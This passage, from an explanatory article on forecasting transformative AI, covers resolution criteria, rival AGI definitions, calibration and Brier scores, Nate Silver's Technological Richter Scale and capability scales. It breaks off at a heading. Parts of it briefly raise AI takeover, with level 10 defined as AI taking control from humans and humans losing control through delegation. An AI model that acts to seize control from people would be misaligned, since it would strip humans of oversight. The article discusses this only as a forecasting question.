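# Rating claims about transformative AI on a numerical scale and calibrating expert and executive forecasts

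## What a claim about transformative AI says and what calibration means

Forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence are statements about how much AI will change the world, how soon, and how likely the change is. Company leaders, AI researchers, economists and professional forecasters all make them, and investors and governments act on them. Many of these forecasts seem to contradict one another. Some do, but others are about different events or changes of very different sizes. A rating scale helps readers see differences in size by putting a number on each claimed change. To decide how far to trust a forecaster, readers can compare that person's past forecasts with what happened.

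### The parts of a claim

Executives often say things like "AI will transform everything within a few years" without specifying an event. "Transform" could mean that most offices use chatbots, or that hardly anyone needs to work. "A few years" could end in 2028 or in 2033. "Will" sounds certain, though the speaker, if pressed, might put the probability at only 60%. A listener also can't tell whether the change is supposed to appear in a laboratory, in ordinary workplaces or in the national statistics.

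That last ambiguity causes a lot of confusion. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, separate three stages:

- capability, when a system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it;
- deployment, when widely used products or workflows include that ability;
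- societal transformation, when the effects on productivity, jobs or security become measurable.

The gaps between the stages can be long. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI must take as long, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months and very capable systems might help deploy themselves. Still, a computer scientist who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

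Here is an invented claim with the gaps filled in: "There is a 30% chance that, by the end of 2030, official figures will show US labour productivity growing by more than 5% in a year." Even a reader who finds 30% absurd will be able to look up the answer in 2031. This is mainly because the claim mentions official figures, which supply the resolution, the rule for deciding whether the forecast came true.

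Resolution rules need to specify how a system will be tested. OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, and the ARC Prize organisation tested it on ARC-AGI-3, which requires a system to work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. If someone had forecast a score above 90% by the end of 2026, whether they were right would depend on which software the rule allowed.

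### Transformative AI and AGI

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined "transformative AI" by its effect on the world. The definition, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, covers AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or bigger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves plenty to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed version with three ways to qualify. AI would qualify if it could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It would also qualify if it could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs, or over half of world wages, in 2016, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour. The third way is for an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, to drive the transition itself. A system could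 therefore count without having a humanlike mind, for example if it was good at speeding up science but poor at much else.

Karnofsky also estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, so by 2036. He held that figure with moderate confidence and was highly confident that the chance was at least 1%. Most public claims are far less specific. Still, it may be hard to judge whether the forecast came true, because Karnofsky conceded that even the longer definition was "far from precise".

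The bar for "transformative" AI is also higher than the word suggests. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* reports that some writers use the term for changes on the scale of electricity, others only for changes on the scale of the industrial revolution, and a few for systems that already exist. Open Philanthropy found that most people who encountered its definition misunderstood it, perhaps because they had heard so much about a "4th industrial revolution". On the Technological Richter Scale (TRS), the statistician Nate Silver's 1-to-10 scale of a technology's impact on society, electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Two people who agree that AI will be "transformative" may therefore expect impacts a whole level apart.

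Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly means a machine that can do any intellectual work a human can, but more precise definitions differ. OpenAI's charter defines it by the ability to do most economically valuable work. Another group of researchers compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, and the 2025 model GPT-5 scored 57% on their measure. The AI researcher François Chollet focuses on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that these definitions measure different quantities, so more evidence about a system may not resolve disagreements between people who use different ones.

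Aguilera Briones tested whether rival definitions of AGI support the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on task performance supported it. Definitions based on psychological testing or learning efficiency did not, and an economic definition was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers. These results rest on one author's scoring and on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so they are of little use for judging the newest models. Experts disagree in the same way. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026) quotes Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, and the AGI researcher Joscha Bach, who thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than today's models need.

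### Why a date needs its definition

In its 2023 survey of AI researchers, the research group AI Impacts asked two similar-sounding questions: when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and when people could build machines to do any *occupation* better and more cheaply. Sarma and colleagues report that the median answers for a 50% chance were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

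An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so it is hard to see why the two forecasts should be 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to the need for economic deployment as well as capability, but the question was only about whether such machines *could* be built. Respondents' reactions to the wording probably explain some of the gap. Someone who quotes "AI researchers expect human-level AI in 2047" has picked one of two answers.

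Forecasts from the public site Metaculus show a smaller version of the same pattern. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) sets a demanding standard. Its criteria begin with a two-hour adversarial Turing test, a conversation by text, image and audio in which judges try to expose the machine. A second Metaculus question asks about "weakly general" AI. On the same day in October 2025, forecasters put the harder event in October 2033 and the weaker one in August 2027. By late 2026 the estimate for Barnett's question had moved earlier, to April 2030. A year of rapid AI progress therefore moved the date by three and a half years, less than the roughly six-year gap between the two definitions.

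A more recent example comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts and skilled forecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers answers from April and May 2026, AGI means a commercially available system that meets two conditions. It must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, and running it must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. (A footnote to the same article defines AGI differently, by comparison with the top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.)

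The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. *If* that happens, the median expert's middle date is 2050. Reporting this as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 would leave out the condition. The overall chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so the even-odds date is later than 2050. The 40% is approximate because the two medians may come from different people.

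Company leaders' forecasts raise the same difficulty. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that the Google DeepMind founder expects AGI, meaning human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, in two to three years. That is about twenty years earlier than LEAP's 2050. Some of the gap surely reflects real disagreement, but Hassabis's definition includes no price limit or panel vote, and nobody can say how much of the gap would remain if both sides answered the same question.

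Even with a fixed definition, a forecast given as a single year doesn't show how uncertain people are. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving two points instead. Surveyed experts, for example, see a 20% chance that full automation becomes feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, a 55-year spread that the median alone wouldn't show.

### Ratings and forecasts

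A rating is a judgement of how large a claimed impact is, while a forecast attaches a probability, a range or a date to a stated outcome. The claim "AI will matter as much as agriculture did" is at level 9 of the TRS whether the speaker thinks it nearly certain or unlikely.

When the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's experts how far AI would have got on the TRS by 2040, they gave both ratings and probabilities. On average, they gave level 8 a 35% chance, level 9 a 24% chance and level 10, the level of the rise of humans, an 11% chance. Someone who gives level 9 a 60% chance shares their definition of the level but thinks AI is more likely to reach it. Someone who insists that AI "will be like electricity" has given a rating but no probability, so it is not yet clear whether they disagree with the experts.

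### Calibration, overconfidence and directional bias

A forecaster is well calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Nobody can judge this from one forecast, because even when a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about three in ten won't happen.

Three hypothetical forecasters, Ada, Ben and Cleo, have each made ten forecasts. Each forecast is about whether a particular AI milestone will arrive by a set date. Ada and Ben forecast the same ten milestones, five of which arrived. Cleo forecast ten others, two of which arrived.

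| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | What happened | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 80% for five, 20% for five | 4 of the first five, 1 of the others | 0.16 |
| Ben | 90% for five, 10% for five | 3 of the first five, 2 of the others | 0.33 |
| Cleo | 50% for all ten | 2 of ten | 0.25 |

Ada is calibrated because four in five of the milestones Ada called 80% likely arrived, as did one in five of those Ada called 20% likely. Ben is overconfident because 60% of the milestones Ben called 90% likely arrived, as did 40% of those Ben called 10% likely. But Ben neither overestimated nor underestimated the total number of arrivals, since Ben's probabilities add up to five expected arrivals and five milestones arrived.

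Cleo has the opposite problem, a directional bias towards expecting too much too soon. Cleo expected five arrivals and got two, but is not overconfident, because a probability of 50% can't be too extreme. Forecasts of dates can be biased too. Suppose someone gives ten ranges of years, each with an 80% chance of containing the true date, and eight of them do. The ranges are wide enough, but if all ten events came later than the middle of their range, the forecaster is biased towards early dates. A reader should correct for overconfidence by pulling Ben's probabilities towards 50%, and for directional bias by moving Cleo's down.

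The last column of the table shows the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. When Ada says 80% and the milestone arrives, she scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. When it does not arrive, she scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Eight of her forecasts score 0.04 and two score 0.64, so her average is 0.16.

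The score reflects how informative the forecasts are, which calibration doesn't. A person who answered 50% to each of Ada's ten questions would be perfectly calibrated, because half the milestones arrived, but the answers would tell nobody anything and would score 0.25. Ada's neat record is also partly luck, because ten forecasts are very few. A forecaster whose 80% really means 80% has only a 41% chance of seeing exactly four out of five such forecasts come true.

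### Base rates

Before looking at the details of a claim, a forecaster can ask how often similar events have happened in the past, which is the base rate. Transformative AI has few precedents. Karnofsky counts two comparable transitions in about 10,000 years, one of them within the past 300 or so, and concludes only that nobody should dismiss another as unprecedented.

The rate implied by the count depends heavily on the window chosen. Two events in 10,000 years imply about a 0.4% chance in any 20-year period, while one in 300 years implies about 7%. Both windows begin near the start of a revolution, which inflates the rate. Karnofsky's figure of at least 10% is higher than both, so it must rest on evidence specific to AI.

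### Why AGI forecasts are hard to check

Ada has a track record because ten milestones came due. AGI is one event, so even after it happens, each forecaster will have only one result. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts by which to judge anyone. Older predictions were mostly informal and vague. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions of AI's arrival, in which expert predictions looked no different from non-expert ones or from past predictions that had already failed.

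People may not even agree that the event has happened. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said of AGI, "I do think we're there." The AGI Society notes that neither specified a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. If Huang is right, everyone who forecast AGI for 2030 chose too late a date, but someone who uses LEAP's definition would keep the question open. LEAP avoids the dispute by letting a majority of its own panel decide. This gives a clear answer, but it makes the forecast partly about what the panelists will come to think.

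Some researchers go further and deny that there is a threshold to forecast, since AI can be expert at programming but weak at simple physical reasoning. Sarma and colleagues reply that a definition covering *all* tasks is coherent even when abilities are uneven. Uneven abilities do make progress hard to judge, because a system that beats humans in 80% of areas could be close to AGI or very far from it.

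That leaves skill on other questions as a guide. Superforecasters have a proven record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes them as the people with the best record at predicting geopolitical events. How well their skill at short-term, well-specified questions carries over to a vague one that may stay open for decades is uncertain. Sarma and colleagues cite as a warning the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of discussion. The disagreement suggests that at least one group was badly wrong, though it doesn't show which. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for weighting experts' knowledge of the field against superforecasters' knowledge of forecasting.

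Forecasts can also affect the outcomes they predict. Gordon Moore called his prediction about computer chips "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies expected to lose to competitors if they fell behind the predicted curve. A confident forecast of when AGI will arrive may likewise help make itself true by attracting money and talent that speed up development.

Smaller questions avoid most of these problems. LEAP also asks, for instance, how long a software task AI will be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. Such questions can be scored within months or a few years using an agreed measure, so forecasters can build up a record like Ada's.

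## The Technological Richter Scale

Nate Silver introduced the Technological Richter Scale (TRS) in *On the Edge*, a 2024 book about gamblers, investors and other people who take risks for a living. He modeled it on the earthquake scale that the physicist Charles Richter created in 1935. The table condenses Silver's descriptions of each level, as quoted by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*.

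| Level | What belongs there | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A half-formed thought | An idea in the shower |
| 2 | An idea that someone carries out but never spreads | A slightly better way to brine a chicken |
| 3 | An idea that enters an official record | A patent or a prototype |
| 4 | An invention that somebody pays for | A product on sale |
| 5 | A commercial success that matters in its category | Cool Ranch Doritos, the leading brand of windscreen wipers |
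| 6 | A contender for technology of the year, with some effects outside its field | Post-it notes (6.0), the video recorder (6.8 or 6.9) |
| 7 | A leading invention of the decade, with a measurable effect on daily life | Credit cards (low 7), social media (high 7) |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century, disruptive throughout society | Electricity, cars, the internet |
| 9 | One of the most important inventions of all time | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
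| 10 | The start of a new epoch for humanity and the planet | AI taking control from humans |

Debates about AI use only the top few levels, and Mowshowitz suggests squeezing the bottom ones together to make more room there.

Level 10 has one precedent, humans becoming the dominant species. Silver links this to the Holocene, the geological epoch that began about 12,000 years ago, though geologists date its start from the end of the last ice age. Farming began around the same time and did much to make humans dominant, so rating agriculture a 9 and human dominance a 10 is a little awkward.

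### Ten times bigger, ten times rarer

A magnitude 7 earthquake shakes the ground ten times as much as a magnitude 6 and is about ten times rarer. Silver gives the TRS both properties, so each level has about ten times the impact of the one below and is about ten times rarer.

The rule that each step up the scale means ten times the impact can't be literally true. It implies that the video recorder, at about 6.85, mattered seven times as much as the Post-it note, which is plausible. But it also implies that electricity, somewhere in the 8s, mattered less than a thousand times as much as the Post-it note. Hospitals, factories and phone networks all depend on electricity, and it is hard to imagine a thousand inventions like the Post-it note making up for its loss. Either each step near the top multiplies impact by far more than ten, or "ten times" is a figure of speech.

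Rarity is easier to check because Silver's labels mention periods of time. Levels 6, 7 and 8 are for technologies of the year, the decade and the century. Silver describes level 9 more loosely, as inventions that people could count on one or two hands, but the natural next label is "technology of the millennium". These labels imply the following rates.

| Level | Label | Arrivals per year | Chance of at least one in 15 years |
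|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Technology of the year | 1 | Almost 100% |
| 7 | Technology of the decade | 0.1 | 78% |
| 8 | Technology of the century | 0.01 | 14% |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | 0.001 | 1.5% |

The last column is 1 − e^(−15r), where r is the yearly rate, assuming technologies arrive independently and at a steady pace. For level 9, this gives a base rate of 1 − e^(−0.015), or about 1.5%, for a new technology in a 15-year window such as 2025 to 2040.

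Silver's examples fit these rates only loosely. Electric power, cars and the internet all arrived within the past 200 years, which gives 0.015 level 8 technologies a year, not far from 0.01. But Silver offers them only as the clearest cases, and adding railways, the telephone, aeroplanes and antibiotics would raise the rate to 0.035. Silver's wording allows for this, since a century can have several *candidates* for its most important technology.

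The estimated chance of another level 9 technology depends on where the count starts, as with Karnofsky's count of past transitions. Agriculture, the wheel, the printing press and nuclear weapons make four in about 12,000 years, which implies a 0.5% chance of another within 15 years. Counting only the past 600 years leaves the printing press and nuclear weapons, which implies a 5% chance, or 2.5% if nuclear weapons don't rate a 9. The shorter window is probably the better guide because many more people now work on new technology and they have more to build on, but two events are too few for a reliable estimate.

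The 1.5% base rate is a reasonable starting point, but the true figure could be a few times higher or lower. It covers every possible technology, so the base rate for AI alone must be smaller. The average LEAP expert's 24% forecast for level 9 by 2040 is therefore based almost entirely on evidence about AI itself.

The rule for rarity fails badly at the lower levels. If one level 6 technology appears a year, the rule implies a thousand a year at level 3, the level of a patent, but the US patent office alone grants more than 300,000 patents a year.

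The rule is also partly circular. If "technology of the century" means the most important one of its century, there will be exactly one per century even if inventions become ten times as important. Silver's levels combine the size of an impact with a ranking against other inventions of the same period. These two measures diverge when the pace of invention changes, which many people expect AI to cause.

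### Disputed placements

Silver rates the blockchain, the shared-ledger technology behind Bitcoin, in the 7s and the microwave oven at 6. Mowshowitz thinks the microwave should rank above the blockchain. In an informal online poll, blockchain lost heavily to several level 6 inventions, and Mowshowitz lowered it to a low 6 at best.

Mowshowitz also compared the microwave and blockchain in dollars. The AI model Claude estimated that microwaves had saved people $4.5 trillion worth of time, while the market value of all cryptocurrencies was about $2 trillion. Silver's ratings imply that blockchain matters roughly ten times as much as the microwave, but on these figures it matters less than half as much. The comparison is crude because it sets decades of saved time against an asset's price at one moment. Mowshowitz suspects that the $2 trillion is inflated, since the owners of many coins could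 never sell them at the quoted price.

A commenter on Mowshowitz's post defended blockchain as a social technology that will have almost no impact until most economically important people can use it cheaply, and a lot of impact after that. The commenter and Mowshowitz may agree about everything that has happened so far, because the commenter is rating blockchain's future impact while Mowshowitz is rating its present impact.

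The rating for credit cards depends on whether it covers only the plastic card, a modest invention, or also the very large electronic payment system behind it. Silver rates them a low 7, below social media. Mowshowitz thinks this is too low, at least if debit cards count, and would accept an 8 because easy payment matters so much to an economy.

Silver admits that nuclear weapons are an odd case. They have little visible effect on daily life in a country that has them, but he rates them a 9 because they were the first invention that could have destroyed humanity. One of Mowshowitz's readers asked whether any conflict of the past quarter-century would have gone differently without them. Even if the answer is no, Silver's rating could stand, because it is based on what nuclear weapons might do, whereas the printing press is a 9 because of what it did. If potential counts, AI could deserve a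 very high rating before it has changed much.

### Where Silver and Mowshowitz place AI

*On the Edge* charts how well or badly things might turn out for humanity depending on the level AI reaches. At level 10, the chart shows even odds of a very good or a very bad outcome.

Mowshowitz accepts that a level 10 outcome would be either extremely good or extremely bad, but thinks the odds of a good one are worse than even. He expects that competition would push people to hand more and more decisions to AIs smarter than themselves, and that humans would lose control even if each AI did what its owner wanted. He finds Silver's odds reasonable at level 9. At level 8 they seem too pessimistic to him, and he would give at least a 70% chance to the best category of outcome. If AI had stopped at level 7, he would have been at least 90% sure of a substantially good result.

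Silver's later statements come without TRS numbers, but some of them translate fairly well. In ChinaTalk's *Nate Silver on AI, Politics, and Power*, an interview from 2025, Silver divided the future into three parts:

- a 25% chance that AI "just blows our socks off" fairly soon;
- a 25% chance that it does so one to three decades later;
- a 50% chance that it matters more than the internet or the car but doesn't fundamentally change how humans deal with one another.

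The internet and the car are both at level 8, so even Silver's most modest scenario is a high 8 or perhaps a 9. The other two scenarios differ only in date, and both could be anything from a strong 9 to a 10.

New Savanna's *Nate Silver on AI and AI as superforcasters* (2025) reproduces an August 2025 conversation between Silver and the economist Tyler Cowen. Silver was slightly disappointed by AI's progress over the previous year, which he placed at about the 40th percentile of what he had expected. He was also less convinced that there would be an "intelligence explosion", a rapid cycle in which AI builds better AI.

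By November 2026 Silver sounded much more alarmed. In a newsletter that month, Silver (2026) called the situation "increasingly unhinged" and said it seemed insane that OpenAI, Anthropic and others were racing towards "recursive superintelligence" without a confident plan to control it. This suggests that Silver had come to take level 10 more seriously, although someone who gave level 10 only a modest probability could also object to the lack of a plan.

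Mowshowitz thought AI was already certain to reach level 8 when the best models were at the level of GPT-4. Even if AI stalled at about the level of GPT-5, Mowshowitz expected companies to make the models at least ten times cheaper, build better software around them and gradually fit them into everyday work, which alone would take AI to about 8.5. But in another informal poll, only 45% of respondents agreed that GPT-5-level models would be enough to make AI as big as the internet.

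Mowshowitz's description of level 8 as "baked in" is a very confident forecast. Mowshowitz concedes that AI had not yet had as much impact as level 7 technologies, and assumes that civilisation carries on more or less normally while people learn to use AI.

Mowshowitz also finds it hard to imagine AI reaching level 9 and staying there. He thinks any large advance beyond GPT-5 would make AI at least a 9. An AI that important would probably either be superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human, or be able to help people build a superintelligence. Creating something smarter than humans would be a 10, whether or not it went well.

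AI kept advancing after GPT-5. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz (2026) was already discussing GPT-6.2 and wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, or might not. Mowshowitz used to describe a stall that leaves AI "only internet big" as the sceptical case. For that outcome to occur now, progress would have to stop at a much higher point than the one described in 2024, or AI's effects would have to be much smaller than Mowshowitz expects.

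### Could AI stay at level 8 or 9?

The best-known case for a lower rating is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet, both at level 8. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent, which in TRS terms means rejecting level 10. Their view is compatible with a 9, because level 9 technologies such as the wheel and the printing press changed history while remaining tools.

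A normal AI could still be extremely capable. In *Five Worlds of AI*, the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Barak describe a world they call "Futurama", where AI easily passes the Turing test and proves hard theorems, but people still use it as a tool. They get used to it, as they got used to losing to computers at chess. Aaronson and Barak expect the effect on humanity to be large and mostly positive, as with earlier technological revolutions. Evidence that AI can do something difficult therefore doesn't show which level it will reach.

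Mowshowitz lists more than thirty arguments against transformative AI and dismisses most of them. One argument Mowshowitz takes seriously is that AI progress may follow an S-curve, rising steeply and then flattening as data runs short and each improvement costs more. The AI companies reported no sign of this, which Mowshowitz admits "proves nothing".

An AI that reached level 9 might also take a long time to reach 10. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates the time between AGI and an AI that could, if it controlled its own laboratories and factories, achieve a century of technological progress in a year. Alexander gives a 25% chance that this gap is under two years, 50% that it is under ten and 75% that it is under fifty. The main reason to expect a short gap is that AI could improve itself. A long gap is plausible because inventors usually need time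 to tinker with one generation of technology before they can see how to build the next.

If AGI is rated a 9 and Alexander's faster AI a 10, there is a 50% chance that AI would stay at level 9 for at least ten years and a 25% chance that it would stay there for at least fifty. If AGI arrived in 2035, AI would probably still be at level 9 in 2040. Even if Mowshowitz is right that a 9 eventually leads to a 10, he could be wrong about whether it happens by a given date.

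In the conversation that New Savanna reproduces, Silver gives another reason for a gap. Silver argues that an AI able to do most desk jobs would still be far from superintelligence, and from an AI that could do physical work, and that people jump too quickly from one to the others. Silver's example was poker, which language models played very badly. Poker opponents keep changing their strategies, whereas a mathematics problem stays the same while the model works on it. The distinction is sensible, but the evidence is about the models of mid-2025.

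Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* accepts that many of the usual obstacles are real, such as regulation, worries about jobs and bottlenecks elsewhere in the economy, but argues that they only cause delay. The essay illustrates this with a story set on the asteroid Ceres, where there are no permits to apply for and no workers to displace. Ten thousand robots land in 2055 and build enough equipment to double their numbers each year, and later every six months. By 2075 there are ten trillion of them.

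The arithmetic is correct, but the story depends on robots that can mine, manufacture and copy themselves without human help. Anyone who doubts that AI will reach level 10 probably doubts that such robots will exist by 2055, so the story is unlikely to change their mind. It is more persuasive to people who think AI could become that capable but still be held up by planning rules.

### Problems with the scale

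Seismologists can calculate an earthquake's magnitude from instrument readings, but no instrument measures a technology's impact. Even user counts can be misleading. A reader commented on the AI Futures blog that, by absolute number of users, the wheel looks unimportant beside a trivial toy in some enormous future population. The wheel ranks far higher when users are counted as a share of everyone alive. Dollar value works tolerably as a measure for microwaves, but the printing press is hard to price.

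Pairwise comparisons avoid the need for a unit. Another of Mowshowitz's readers proposed ranking technologies by Elo, the system that rates chess players by who beats whom. Mowshowitz's polls were a small step toward this, with electricity comfortably beating cars and the internet, which are also at level 8. Enough such votes would give a fairly reliable order, but they wouldn't show how much bigger one technology is than another, because voters may agree almost unanimously even when the difference is small.

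Ratings of older technologies also depend on hindsight. Nobody in 1300 could have known what printing would do to Europe. One reader goes too far, though, in claiming that printing existed in Asia for a thousand years with little cultural effect, since printed books were important to Chinese scholarship and religion. Historians also credit early inventions with whatever people later built on them. The internet runs on electricity, and it is unclear whether its effects should raise the rating of both. There has been no time for later inventions to add to AI's rating in this way, so comparing its effects today with the full record of electricity may understate its eventual importance.

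A rating also leaves out how fast a technology spreads. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) contrasts the slow spread of electricity and the internet with the almost immediate transformation that believers in imminent superintelligence expect. Two technologies with the same eventual impact would get the same rating even if one spread over eighty years and the other over eight, though the faster one would give workers and governments much less time to adapt.

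The scale also doesn't distinguish good effects from bad ones. A future in which AI ends disease and one in which it kills everyone are both 10s. Silver's chart separately shows how good or bad each level would be, but people who quote a rating usually leave that out.

Averaging ratings can also mislead. Suppose someone gives level 8 a 50% chance and level 10 a 50% chance, because they agree with Mowshowitz that AI can't stop at 9. Their average rating is 9, a level they have ruled out. If each step meant ten times the impact, the average impact would be about 50 times that of a level 8 technology, or a rating of 9.7. If the levels are only ordered labels, like small, medium and large, neither average is meaningful. It is safer to report the probability of each level, as LEAP does.

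A decimal rating on the Technological Richter Scale (TRS), such as 6.85, looks like a measurement although it is one person's impression. In *The Doom Franchise*, the machine learning researcher Ben Recht (2026) accuses people who forecast disaster from AI of using charts, numbers and simulations to create an "illusory objectivity", much as computer models did for predictions of overpopulation in the 1970s. His target is not the TRS, but the criticism also applies to its decimal ratings. Whole levels are less misleading. Most people would agree that electricity belongs above the video recorder, and the scale needs little more precision than that to be useful.

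### Separating size from consequences

*Book Review*, Mowshowitz's review of *On the Edge*, calls the scale "very good Rhetorical Innovation". The scale is most useful in arguments about whether AI is dangerous. Mowshowitz observes that most serious arguments for optimism are that AI won't reach level 10, not that humanity will be fine if it does. Someone who expects an 8 might agree that a 9 or above would be very worrying. That person and Mowshowitz disagree about which level AI will reach but largely agree about the consequences, so they should be discussing whether AI progress will continue.

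A single probability of disaster hides this distinction. Suppose two people both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% and think only a level 10 AI could cause one. The first gives level 10 a 20% chance, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if it happens (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1). The second gives level 10 an 80% chance, but only a 12.5% chance of catastrophe if it happens (0.8 × 0.125 = 0.1). If both learned that AI would certainly reach level 10, the first person's estimate would rise to 50% and the second's to only 12.5%.

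Ratings can also reveal agreement between people who look like opponents. The blog Second Thoughts usually argues that people overestimate AI's near-term impact, and some readers regard its author as an AI sceptic. Yet the author sees a strong case that people will create what the essay calls "Richter 10.0 AI" within 50 years. Someone who expects the same thing by 2030 agrees with the author about the size of the change and disagrees only about when it will happen.

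## Other numerical scales for rating claims

Besides the TRS, researchers have proposed a coarser scale of impact and several scales of what AI systems can do. Astronomers also use scales, but to tell the public how seriously to take a report that may well be false.

### Three grades of transformative AI

Because people use "transformative AI" for such different amounts of change, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, split the term into three grades:

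- Narrowly transformative AI could cause practically irreversible change, mainly in one area such as warfare or education. The historical comparison is the effect of nuclear weapons on warfare.
- Transformative AI could do the same across most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did.
- Radically transformative AI could also cause radical shifts in measures of human progress and well-being, on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

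A change is practically irreversible if nobody could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. For instance, getting rid of electricity would probably kill a great many people by disrupting healthcare and trade.

The upper two grades roughly match levels 8 and 9 of the TRS, but nuclear weapons are an exception. Silver rates them a 9 for what they could do, while Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone put them in the lowest grade because they have changed few areas of life. But the grades are supposed to depend on *potential* impact, and a nuclear war could certainly drastically worsen most measures of human well-being, so nuclear weapons seem to belong in the top grade as defined.

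Another problem is that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use the word "potential" without setting a minimum probability. Someone who calls a system "radically transformative" in their sense could think the radical outcome is likely or merely possible.

They also ask whether AI would have to pass through the lower grades before reaching the top one. Steam power grew into the industrial revolution, but nuclear weapons did not lead directly to any broader change. If AI could skip the lower grades, its modest effects so far would be poor evidence against a radical change later.

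### Levels of AGI

The best-known capability scale comes from Google DeepMind. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023) rates a system on how well it does tasks compared with people (performance) and how wide a range of tasks it can do that well (generality).

| Performance level | Compared with people | Narrow example | General example |
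|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

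Level 0 is for software without AI, such as a calculator. From level 2 up, systems are compared only with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is judged against that of fluent writers. To be rated at a given level, a general system must reach it on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills.

The scale helps with arguments about whether AGI exists, because the rival definitions correspond to different levels. Morris and colleagues assign level 1 to Agüera y Arcas's view that language models were already AGI in 2023, and level 4 to OpenAI's definition. When Jensen Huang announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, he was making a much bolder claim if he meant level 4 than if he meant level 1, which on Agüera y Arcas's view had been reached three years earlier.

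A September 2025 revision renamed level 4, originally called "Virtuoso". The revision still listed no general system above level 1, but its examples date from 2023, so it doesn't show where today's models would rank.

Nobody can apply the scale strictly yet, because Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks count or what share of them a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%. Aguilera Briones adds that the percentiles need to be specified more fully and that there is no set procedure for revising the levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also consider "narrow" and "general" too few categories. A system that handles a third of all office tasks doesn't fit well in either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five degrees of generality instead.

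Performance levels are also a poor measure of impact, because Morris and colleagues rate what a system could do, not what people get out of it. They put the image generator DALL-E 2 at level 3, although most users got worse results because good prompts were hard to write. AlphaFold is at the top performance level, but few people would rate it above electricity on the TRS.

Three of the same researchers later helped write a more detailed proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It would test systems on ten mental faculties, such as memory, attention and social cognition, and publish a profile showing the percentage of people the system beats on each. The comparison group is a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, which makes high percentiles easier to reach. Because most adults can't program, a system could beat the median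 adult at programming and still be far worse than the median programmer. The profiles published so far describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues think existing tests are inadequate, with large gaps in areas such as attention and learning.

### A percentage score for AGI

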